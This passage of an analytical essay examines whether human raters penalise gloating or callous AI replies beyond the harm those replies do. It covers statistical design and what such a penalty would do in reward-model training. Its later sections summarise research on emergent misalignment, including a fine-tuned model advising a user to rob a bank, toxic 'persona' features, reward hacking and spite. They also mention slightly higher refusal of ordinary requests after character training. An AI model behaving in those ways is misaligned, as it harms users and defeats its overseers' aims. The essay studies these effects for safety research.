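| β₀ | Average for the neutral reply after a $40 loss, assistant in use | 60 |
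| β₁ | Effect of glee when the assistant is in use | −12 |
| β₂ | Effect of the larger loss | −20 |
| β₃ | Effect of retiring and discarding on the neutral reply | −1 |
| β₄ | Change in the effect of glee after retiring and discarding | +7 |
| u₀ᵢ | How much more generous or strict rater i is than the average rater | varies |
| u₁ᵢ | How far rater i's reaction to glee differs from the average | varies |
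| w₀ⱼ | How far ratings in scenario j are above or below average | varies |
| w₁ⱼ to w₄ⱼ | How far each of the four effects differs in scenario j | varies |
| εᵢⱼ | Whatever else affects this one rating | varies |

The β terms are *fixed effects*, the averages the experimenter wants to know. The u and w terms are *random effects*. The model treats the raters and scenarios as samples and uses these terms to estimate how much such people and incidents vary. There is no u term for the larger loss because each rater sees at most one reply to a customer who lost $400, so the model couldn't separate a rater's personal reaction to the loss from chance.

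*How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* (Brysbaert and Debeer, 2025) uses made-up data to show why the w terms matter. Ten 18-year-olds and ten 75-year-olds rate the attractiveness of ten young faces. The young raters give higher scores on average (3.89 against 3.30), and an ordinary test finds the difference significant (p = 0.029). But just over half of the difference comes from one face, which the young raters score at 4.8 and the older raters at 1.8. When the model treats the faces as a sample, as well as the raters, the difference is no longer significant (p = 0.144). A single scenario in which gloating is especially shocking could mislead an experimenter in the same way.

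Many analyses include the *random intercepts*, u₀ and w₀, but leave out *random slopes*, the terms that let an effect vary. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), for example, uses random intercepts for the evaluator and the transcript to compare expert ratings of AI counsellors. These intercepts account for some evaluators being stricter than others, but not for evaluators reacting differently to the counsellors.

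Leaving out slopes can produce false positives. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, simulated a design like this one, in which one factor varied between participants and the other within them. There was no real interaction, so a test at the 5% level should have been significant about 5% of the time. In a model with only intercepts, it was significant 17% of the time with four ratings per participant in each condition, and 40% of the time with 16. Adding the slope brought the rate down to about 6%. The equivalent slope in the rating study is u₁, and without it, a 7-point drop that is only chance could appear significant.

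Statisticians disagree about how many slopes to include. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, recommend every slope that the design justifies. Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Parsimonious Mixed Models*, argue for simpler models, since a small data set may not support so many terms. With only 20 scenarios, the model above might well fail to fit. In Barr's simulations, models that kept only the slope for the interaction under test did nearly as well as full ones. To test the 7-point drop, the experimenter should therefore drop other slopes before u₁ and w₄.

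She should also check how the software codes the conditions. With the zeros and ones above, β₁ is the effect of glee for an assistant in use. Some programs use −0.5 and +0.5 instead, which makes the coefficient for glee −8.5, the average of −12 and −5. Brysbaert and Debeer prefer that coding when a model contains an interaction, but either is fine if the experimenter reports which she used. Anyone who read −8.5 as the total cue effect in ordinary use would understate that effect by 3.5 points.

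The drop needs to be tested separately, by testing β₄. The estimate is 7, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 11.3. If the gap had been significant for the assistant in use but not for the retired one, that alone would not show that the two gaps differed.

### From choices to scores

Suppose that a separate group of raters chooses between the neutral and gleeful replies, and 73% choose the neutral one. The odds are 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of the odds is

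ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1.0

In the reward-model formula, this *log-odds* figure is the difference between the two responses' scores: r(x, neutral) − r(x, gleeful) ≈ 1.0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on such differences, and warns against treating the raw score as an absolute measure of value. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that with enough comparisons the fitted scores approach the true ones, but only up to an added constant, so scores of 3 and 2 mean the same as 103 and 102.

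The constant makes the harm equivalent hard to estimate from a reward model's scores. Developers normally compare replies to the same complaint, and the complaint fixes the loss, so they could add any number to the scores of all replies to the customer who lost $400 without changing any predicted choice. The difference between the model's scores for a reply to her and a reply to the customer who lost $40 is therefore not a reliable measure of how much the loss matters. The forced trade-off avoids this problem because raters compare two assistants whose customers lost different amounts. If 84% judged that the neutral assistant whose customer lost $400 did worse than the one whose customer lost $40, the log-odds would be about 1.66. Glee would again have 0.6 times the effect of the larger loss, provided that raters used the same standard in both choices.

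When nearly all raters prefer the same reply, a few careless clicks can change the estimated gap a great deal. Going from 98% to 99% raises the log-odds by 0.7, whereas going from 73% to 74% raises them by only 0.05. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* accordingly favours comparing replies that are fairly close in score. Ties also affect the estimate. If half the raters had answered "about the same" and the 73% described only the rest, counting each tie as half a vote for each reply would reduce the log-odds from 1.0 to 0.47.

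The formula also assumes that all raters share one scale of value. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among several assumptions that often fail in practice, including the assumption that annotators don't differ. The experimenter can't tell from the percentage alone whether many raters have a mild preference or a few have a strong one, and would need repeated choices by the same raters across several scenarios to find out.

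### Adjusting for perceived harm

Random assignment makes the two groups of raters alike, but that likeness is lost if we ask everyone after the rating how serious the loss was and then compare only raters who gave the same answer. The gleeful reply may make the loss seem more serious, so the raters who call it serious after that reply may include some who would not have done so after a neutral one. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) explains this problem.

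Suppose half of the raters are tender-hearted and half are tough. Tender-hearted raters give the neutral reply 50 and the gleeful one 38, and tough raters give them 70 and 58, so glee lowers everyone's rating by 12 points. After the neutral reply, half of the tender-hearted raters and none of the tough ones call the loss serious. After the gleeful reply, all of the tender-hearted raters and half of the tough ones do. Suppose too that calling the loss serious doesn't affect anyone's rating.

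| Raters' view of the loss | Neutral reply | Gleeful reply | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 50.0 | 44.7 | 5.3 |
| Not serious | 63.3 | 58.0 | 5.3 |

The adjusted effect is 5.3 points, but the true effect is 12. The gleeful remark has moved some tough raters, who give higher scores, into the "serious" group, which raises that group's average for the gleeful reply. If the tender-hearted raters were the more generous ones, with the two sets of scores swapped, the same adjustment would give 18.7 points. Montgomery and colleagues show that this kind of bias can be any size and go in either direction.

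*Mediation analysis* divides an effect into a part that passes through some belief and a part that does not. In this example, it would attribute 6.7 of the 12 points to perceived harm, when in fact none pass through it. The experimenter assigned the replies at random but not the raters' opinions of the harm, so the analysis relies on the assumption that nothing else influences both opinion and rating. That assumption is false here because tender-heartedness influences both. In real data, a rater might also call the loss serious to justify a low mark she has already given. Mediation results can help an experimenter choose which belief to vary next, but they can't prove that the belief caused the ratings. The same caution applies to Wheat and Goodwin's finding about executions, because they measured how evil and how dangerous participants thought the murderer was but did not vary those beliefs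 separately.

The mistake is common. Montgomery and colleagues examined 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014 and found that 46.7% had adjusted for or selected on something the treatment could have affected. In 12% of the studies, the article's own results showed that the treatment had affected it.

Dropping raters who fail a check causes the same bias. If the experimenter removes everyone who missed the evasion in the evasive reply, she keeps only attentive readers of that reply but both attentive and careless readers of the neutral one. She can safely adjust for anything recorded before raters see the reply, such as their age or their scores for a few ordinary replies. To deal with perceived harm, she has to vary it or have raters record it first, as described earlier.

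### Severe losses and pooled signals

Suppose another version of the study uses a loss of $4,000. If the logarithmic scale still holds and glee still matters as much, raters would want to give the neutral reply 20 on average and the gleeful reply 8. With a standard deviation of 25 points, about 21% of raters would want to rate the neutral reply below zero, and about 37% the gleeful reply. Because zero is the lowest rating allowed, they would all give zero. The recorded averages would be about 23.0 and 14.5, and the gap would be 8.5 points instead of 12.

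When the harm is severe, ratings may already be too low to fall much further for bad character. Someone who overlooked this *floor effect*, which could also affect the undelivered reply, might wrongly conclude that people care less about character when the harm is severe. The main comparison should therefore use a loss for which the neutral reply scores near the middle of the scale. The experimenter can also report how many raters gave each reply a zero, and check her result with a statistical model that treats a zero as "zero or lower".

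Averaging over the four signals also hides differences between them. Suppose that callousness lowers ratings by 4 points, glee by 12 and defiance by 9, while evasiveness raises them by 3 because many raters miss it. The pooled effect is a drop of 5.5 points, which matches none of the signals and hides the fact that evasiveness raises ratings. Each signal needs its own coefficient. The tests also need a stricter significance threshold, because four independent tests at the 5% level have a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive.

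### When a difference is not significant

Suppose the callous reply scores only 1.5 points below the neutral one when the assistant is retired and the rating discarded, with a standard error of 1.9. The difference is not significant (p = 0.43), but this doesn't show that callousness had no effect. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 articles that discussed a non-significant result, and estimated that between 76% and 85% of such articles misread it as showing no effect. They also counted softer wording that earlier surveys had not, such as saying that two groups were "similar". Still, none of the articles had stated the smallest effect that its authors would care about.

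An *equivalence test* begins with that figure. The experimenter chooses a margin, say 3 points in either direction, and treats any smaller difference as negligible. She then tests the claim that callousness lowers the rating by at least 3 points and the claim that it raises the rating by at least 3. If she can reject both at the 5% level, she can conclude that any effect is negligible. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie within the margin, which is the rule the pilot used for matching harm.

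For the callous reply, the interval runs from −1.6 to 4.6 points, where positive numbers mean that callousness lowered the rating. She can reject a rise of 3 points (p = 0.009) but not a drop of 3 (p = 0.21), so the result is inconclusive. A study of this size could not have rejected both. With a standard error of 1.9, the interval extends 3.1 points on either side of the estimate, so it would include both a 3-point rise and a 3-point drop even if the estimate were exactly zero.

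A larger study could find a difference that is real but negligible. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, point out that a test of difference and a test of equivalence can both succeed. With the same 1.5-point estimate and a standard error of 0.6, the 90% interval would run from 0.5 to 2.5 points, which excludes zero but stays within the margin. Getting the standard error that low would probably take more raters and more scenarios, with at least 70 scenarios if the effect of callousness has a standard deviation of 5 points across them.

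The conclusion depends heavily on the margin, so the choice of margin needs justifying. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, bases it on the smallest effect worth caring about. Here that effect can be expressed in dollars of harm. The three-point margin corresponds to raising the loss from $40 to about $56.50, so a character signal counts as negligible if it affects ratings less than an extra $16.50 of harm would. Anyone who thinks that too much or too little can compare the interval with their own margin.

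Researchers can also set the margin at the smallest difference people notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* reports that researchers use 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale for back pain, because that is the change at which patients begin to say they feel "slightly better" rather than "equal". An experimenter could similarly find the gap in scores at which raters stop describing two replies as about the same.

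Sometimes there is no good basis for choosing a margin. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* applied equivalence tests to coefficients from its fitted models, as the rating study would. For changes over time, it used a margin of a tenth of a standard deviation because it had found no comparable data. With a standard deviation of 25, that would be 2.5 points here. A conventional figure is better than none, but it doesn't show that people would regard a smaller difference as trivial.

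### Reading the results

These readings assume that the outputs passed the pilot, that raters understood the instructions and that the margin is 3 points. "Both changes" means that the assistant is retired and the rating is discarded.

| Result | Reading it permits |
|---|---|
| The 90% interval for the ordinary gap lies within the margin. | The signal makes a negligible difference overall, though opposite effects may be cancelling out. |
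| The ordinary gap is not significant, and its 90% interval extends beyond the margin. | None. The study is too small to tell. |
| There is a clear gap in ordinary use, and the 90% interval after both changes lies within the margin. | Expected consequences account for nearly all of the effect. Any vice penalty is negligible in this setting, unless something else offsets it. |
| The gap shrinks but stays above the margin, as from 12 points to 5. | Part of the effect depends on expected consequences. The rest is at most an upper bound on the vice penalty. |
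| The gap is large, and both changes alter it by a negligible amount. | Expected consequences explain little of the effect. Other rival explanations remain. |
| The gap survives all five changes of circumstance but shrinks when the sentence comes from a film script. | The amount by which it shrinks estimates the vice penalty for this signal. |
| The gap is just as large when the sentence comes from a film script. | Raters dislike the words. There is no evidence of a vice penalty. |
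| The gap shrinks only for severe losses, where many raters give zero. | None about character, because the scale may have run out of room. |
| Perceived harm differs between the versions. | The total cue effect stands, but part of it may come from perceived harm. Adjusting for raters' answers won't show how much. |
| One or two scenarios produce most of the gap. | The effect holds for those scenarios and needs testing in new ones. |

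## What a vice penalty would do in training

If the experiment finds a vice penalty, the developer might want to remove it because raters are supposed to be judging harm, or keep it because a callous assistant is a bad product and perhaps a dangerous one. The ratings alone aren't enough to decide, because the choice depends on how the penalty affects a system trained on them.

### From a low mark to a different system

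Matched outputs do equal harm, but the replies compared in ordinary training often differ in harm. Suppose a customer asks how to recover her costs after a missed flight, and the system can give two replies. The polite reply leaves out a form, so she loses $120. The gleeful reply includes the form, so she loses only $40, but it adds that her bad luck was funny. Suppose raters know both outcomes.

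In the invented figures of the previous section, glee lowered a reply's score by 1.0 and a tenfold increase in the loss lowered it by 1.66. A reward model that has learned both effects would score a reply that costs the customer L dollars as

r = −1.66 × log₁₀(L / 40) − 1.0 × G

where G is 1 for a gleeful reply and 0 for a polite one. The polite reply scores −0.79 and the gleeful one −1.00. The model therefore predicts that 55% of raters will prefer the polite reply, although it costs the customer three times as much. The polite reply would keep winning until it cost her about $160.

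The last stage of training turns this narrow lead into a wide one. The system that best balances high scores against the usual penalty for moving away from its reference version gives each reply with a probability proportional to

(reference probability) × exp(r / β)

where β is the strength of that penalty. If the reference version gives the two replies equally often and β is 0.1, the trained system gives the polite reply eight times as often as the gleeful one.

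The reward model learns the total cue effect, whatever the raters' reasons were. In the worked example, the vice penalty was at most 5 of the effect's 12 points. The table shows what happens if the penalty was the full 5 points and the developer removes it.

| Effect of glee on the score | Raters who prefer the polite reply | How often the trained system gives it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | less than 0.1% |
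| −0.58 (vice penalty removed) | 45% | 11% |
| −1.0 (total cue effect) | 55% | 89% |

Here the vice penalty alone determines which reply the system learns to give, but a larger difference in harm would outweigh it. At a loss of $400, for example, the polite reply would score lower even with the full penalty in place.

The example leaves out a third reply, polite and complete, which would score 0 and beat both of the others. If the system can already write that reply, the penalty does little damage. The penalty is most dangerous when the system can learn to change its tone much more easily than it can learn to reduce harm. That may be common, because dropping a rude sentence takes no knowledge of refund forms. The example also optimistically assumes that raters know about the $120. A rater who doesn't notice the missing form sees only a polite reply and a rude one, so her choice gives the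 reward model information about tone but none about harm.

### What one reward model learned about tone

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly a reward model's scores depend on features of a text. They had GPT-4 Turbo label entries in the HH-RLHF dataset for 19 features, including harmlessness, eloquence and positive sentiment. They then compared the scores from two versions of an open-source reward model, only one of which had been trained on that dataset.

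Before this training, harmless entries scored 0.85 points lower than harmful ones with the other features held constant, and afterwards they scored 2.09 points higher. The advantage for eloquent entries fell from 1.40 points to 0.81, and positive sentiment also raised scores. Training on people's choices therefore made the model's scores depend much more on harm, though they still depended partly on manner. However, a language model assigned the labels, and a callous tone might have made it more likely to label an entry "harmful".

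The researchers also had a language model reword about 1% of the entries in a different tone, and analysed those whose labels for helpfulness and harmlessness stayed the same. The reward model agreed with people's choices on 74% of pairs before the rewording and 71% after it. The odds that the model would switch to disagreeing with people rose by 13% when the entry they preferred became less positive, and by 12% when the rejected entry became more positive.

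These are small effects in a small, older model. Positive sentiment is also a poor stand-in for good character, since the gleeful remark is cheerful. A developer can test this more directly by scoring the matched outputs with her own reward model. If a language model wrote the outputs, she can apply the two-way rewriting described earlier. The test needs no raters and takes minutes, but it measures only the total cue effect.

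### Why the penalty may be an error

If raters choose the polite reply for its tone, the data doesn't show that the other reply was less harmful. In the example above, it suggests that the other reply was more harmful. Developers pay for every comparison, and they can't learn about harm from the ones decided by tone.

A system can also learn to sound decent without becoming any safer, for example by dropping the amused remark without correcting the visa data. If systems that gloat are also more likely to do harm, training them not to gloat could even remove a warning sign for users while leaving the harmful tendency in place.

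Some evidence suggests that a model can appear to have good character while behaving badly. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a model to follow a written set of principles, then rewarded it for breaking them. It still learned to misbehave, and its reasoning contained more justifications than the reasoning of a model without the character training. But the researchers rewarded misbehaviour directly, whereas a vice penalty would only fail to discourage harm done politely.

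A model may also apply the lesson about tone where it does not belong. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports fine-tuning models on examples that were appropriate in their own setting, then testing them in settings where the same behaviour was wrong. Rates of misaligned answers about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. By analogy, a model that has learned to avoid any hint of coldness might soften a warning that ought to be blunt. The study did not test tone, so its figures do not show how large that effect would be.

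The most speculative objection is that raters could pass on their punitive attitudes to AI systems. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate others' preferences, at least under some conditions, and counts retributivism as one form of it. The organisation worries that spiteful AI systems would be more willing to enter destructive conflicts or cause suffering for its own sake. A system might become spiteful, for example, by learning from people who retaliate even when it does them no good. The organisation proposes, among other remedies, filtering out human feedback that could select for spite.

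A vice penalty would have this effect only if raters had a retributive motive and the system acquired the wish to punish, not just the habit of avoiding what raters punish. Some of the penalty may instead reflect distaste. A low mark for gloating also doesn't give the system an example of retaliation to imitate. It only makes gloating less likely, and since gloating is a sign of spite, it might reduce spite too. The worry applies better to AI judges, which developers train to imitate raters' verdicts, and to replies about how to treat wrongdoers, where raters with punitive attitudes may prefer punitive advice.

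Center on Long-Term Risk reports no experiment. It is not confident that developers can reduce spite in a system whose goals have gone wrong, because it is unclear whether motives that form early in training last. It also wants AI systems to be able to punish uncooperative behaviour as a deterrent, so a filter would have to distinguish deterrence from spite. For now, the argument is a reason to test trained systems for punitive attitudes, but a weak reason to discard ratings.

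### Why the penalty may prevent harm

The case for keeping the penalty begins with *emergent misalignment*, the 2025 discovery that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

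Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code framed as educational, according to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The educational version is close to a matched-output comparison, because the code is insecure either way but the apparent intention differs. The match isn't perfect, since a student who wants an example of insecure code isn't harmed by getting one. Still, both the content of the answers and what they implied about their author seem to have mattered.

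In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same spread after training models on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice told them to rob a bank. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on a reasoning model when a grader rewarded wrong answers. That result is more relevant to ratings because the model received only scores and no bad examples to copy.

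To find out why, they compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. The feature that most strongly controlled the bad behaviour, which they called a "toxic persona", responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other influential features responded to sarcasm. They suggest that a model learns many characters from its initial training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with the rest of those characters' behaviour.

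Later work supports parts of this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open models. Strengthening single features in well-behaved models produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

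If this account is right, rewarding a gloating reply could strengthen a character that also does harm in other situations. Marking the reply down could weaken that character, even if the rater only wanted the system to get what it deserved.

The reverse also seems to happen. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data for an OpenAI model with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution. The model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. When the added conversations were only about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Rewarding general helpfulness on the full set of conversations produced no significant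 improvement, so the gains came from rewarding those traits.

However, the traits in that study are mostly matters of conduct. A grader who rewards a model for admitting uncertainty is judging something that affects the user, but a rater who objects to an amused remark may not be. The training also made the model refuse ordinary requests slightly more often (2.7%, against 1.5%), though it improved on 19 of 20 evaluations even when the researchers counted only questions both models answered.

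### Does bad manner spread, or only bad advice?

The effect of a vice penalty depends mainly on whether the signs of vice or the harmful content causes misalignment to spread. Two of the main studies suggest different answers. Wang and colleagues compared obviously wrong advice, which was often cartoonish, with subtly wrong advice that sounded technical and sensible. The subtle advice caused slightly more misalignment, and a penalty on apparent vice would presumably miss most of it.

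Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, got nearly the opposite result with two smaller open models. They fine-tuned the models either on incorrect advice or on answers that GPT-5 had written in the role of an evil assistant. The evil answers caused marked misalignment without reducing general knowledge, while the incorrect advice caused almost no misalignment. The researchers conclude that character drives the spread of misalignment. But they had told GPT-5 to focus on inflicting harm and causing suffering, so the evil answers differed from the incorrect advice in content as well as character. The two studies also used different models and judges, and it is unclear which difference explains the conflict.

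A small forum study, *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, comes closer to isolating tone. Its author had a language model add swear words to factual answers about encyclopaedia topics, then used two checks to remove rewrites that changed the facts or insulted the reader, which left about 2,000 answers. After training on them, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model behaved much like a person who swears a lot. The author read the 75 replies that an AI judge had rated worst and considered only about 10 clearly malicious, while the model trained on the original answers had produced none.

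Training on tone alone therefore seems able to spread some bad behaviour, although the evidence comes from one small model judged by one reader, and the tone signals rudeness more than cruelty. Another forum post, *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, reports that training on crude but harmless answers also made bad behaviour spread. *megasilverfist's shortform*, written later by the person who ran the profanity study, reports that different kinds of training seem to produce distinct directions of misalignment inside the model. If so, a penalty for callousness might not protect against the kind of misalignment that insecure code causes. These results are preliminary, and nobody seems to have tested training on glee or callousness with the facts held constant.

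The character-based explanation is also disputed. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training both makes a model adopt a bad character and damages its ability to tell characters apart. A common fine-tuning method trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025) varied the add-on's size and found that misalignment peaked at intermediate sizes, which suggests that the method may cause part of the effect. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) likewise finds that misalignment depends on the training method, and describes the bad answers as rare but broad in content.

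Even if the account is correct, good character learned early in training may not last. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models whose initial training text about AI gave them lower rates of misalignment still became misaligned after harmful fine-tuning. A vice penalty could not be expected to offset other rewards that favour harm.

On balance, there is strong evidence that the effects of narrow training can spread, but weak evidence that visible vice is what spreads. The experiments also differ from the policy, because they mostly show what happens when developers train a model on bad behaviour. A developer who merely stopped penalising gloating would not be training the model to gloat.

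### The rater's motive and the penalty's effect

These effects do not depend on why raters gave the low marks. Penalising glee might make systems safer even if raters wanted only to punish it, or it might favour polite replies that do more harm even if raters meant to protect customers.

Knowing raters' motive helps predict where else they will apply the penalty. A rater concerned with consequences should stop deducting marks if she learns that a system's manner doesn't predict its later conduct, but a rater with a retributive motive has no reason to stop, so correcting her beliefs about harm will not remove the penalty. Developers therefore need to know the motive if they want to change the marks, but they need to study the trained systems to decide whether to do so.

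### What a developer could do

*Separate scales* for harm and manner would let the developer, rather than the raters, decide how much each should count. But people can let manner influence their scores for other qualities, as the study of assertive outputs found. AI judges have a similar problem. In the profanity study, a judge explicitly told to ignore swearing still gave lower scores to some harmless replies that contained it, though the instructions seemed to help.

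A safer version would use different raters for each scale and give the harm raters a neutral rewrite of the reply. The developer can test whether this works by comparing their scores with harm scores from raters who read the original. She also has to decide beforehand whether an insult to the customer counts as harm, because the rewrite removes it.

*Revised guidelines* would cost less. Developers already use guidelines to change what raters reward, as Anthropic did when it told raters to prefer less evasive replies. Randomly assigning guidelines, as described earlier, would show how far raters follow them. It would be better to ask raters to mark down contempt for the user but never to prefer a reply that leaves her worse off than to give them a rule such as "ignore tone", which is risky because it tells them to overlook signs of vice that may predict harm. Pairs like the polite $120 reply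 and the gleeful $40 one offer an easy way to check whether raters can apply the better rule.

*Reweighting* keeps the ratings unchanged but changes what the reward model learns from them. The developer could give more weight to comparisons in which both replies have a similar tone, so that harm has more influence. She could also add back the estimated vice penalty when a reply contains a character signal, as in the middle row of the earlier table. Revel and colleagues propose a related step but do not test it. Developers would label the features of each entry and balance unintended ones, such as sentiment, across the values they want to teach.

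Adding the penalty back requires a good estimate of its size. If the estimate is too high, the correction exceeds the penalty and training rewards the system for gloating. Given the experiments on emergent misalignment, overcorrecting is worse than undercorrecting, so a developer should correct for less than the full estimate.

*Leaving the penalty in place* requires no work and keeps whatever protection it gives. The best support for it comes from the persona studies and from the gains that Jagadeesh and colleagues got by rewarding good traits, although neither tested a penalty for tone. It makes most sense if the developer's data contains few comparisons in which the nastier reply is the less harmful one. She can count these in a sample of her data, using the harm scores for neutral rewrites.

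To compare all four policies, the developer could train several copies of the same model under each one, using the same set of replies, and then measure two things. The first is how much harm the copies' replies do, judged from neutral rewrites so that tone cannot affect the result. The second is how often the copies give malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as the 44 that Wang and colleagues used. If the penalty is an error, copies trained without it should do less harm and give malicious answers no more often. If it protects against a harmful character, copies trained without it should give malicious answers more often.

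The policies would differ only if the training data contained enough gloating and callous replies, and ordinary data may not. Even then, the malicious answers might not appear. In Wang and colleagues' tests, misalignment appeared only once at least a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but the "toxic persona" feature became more active when 5% was wrong. A developer who can measure such features should track them as well, because a harmful character could grow stronger in a policy well before the policy's answers change.
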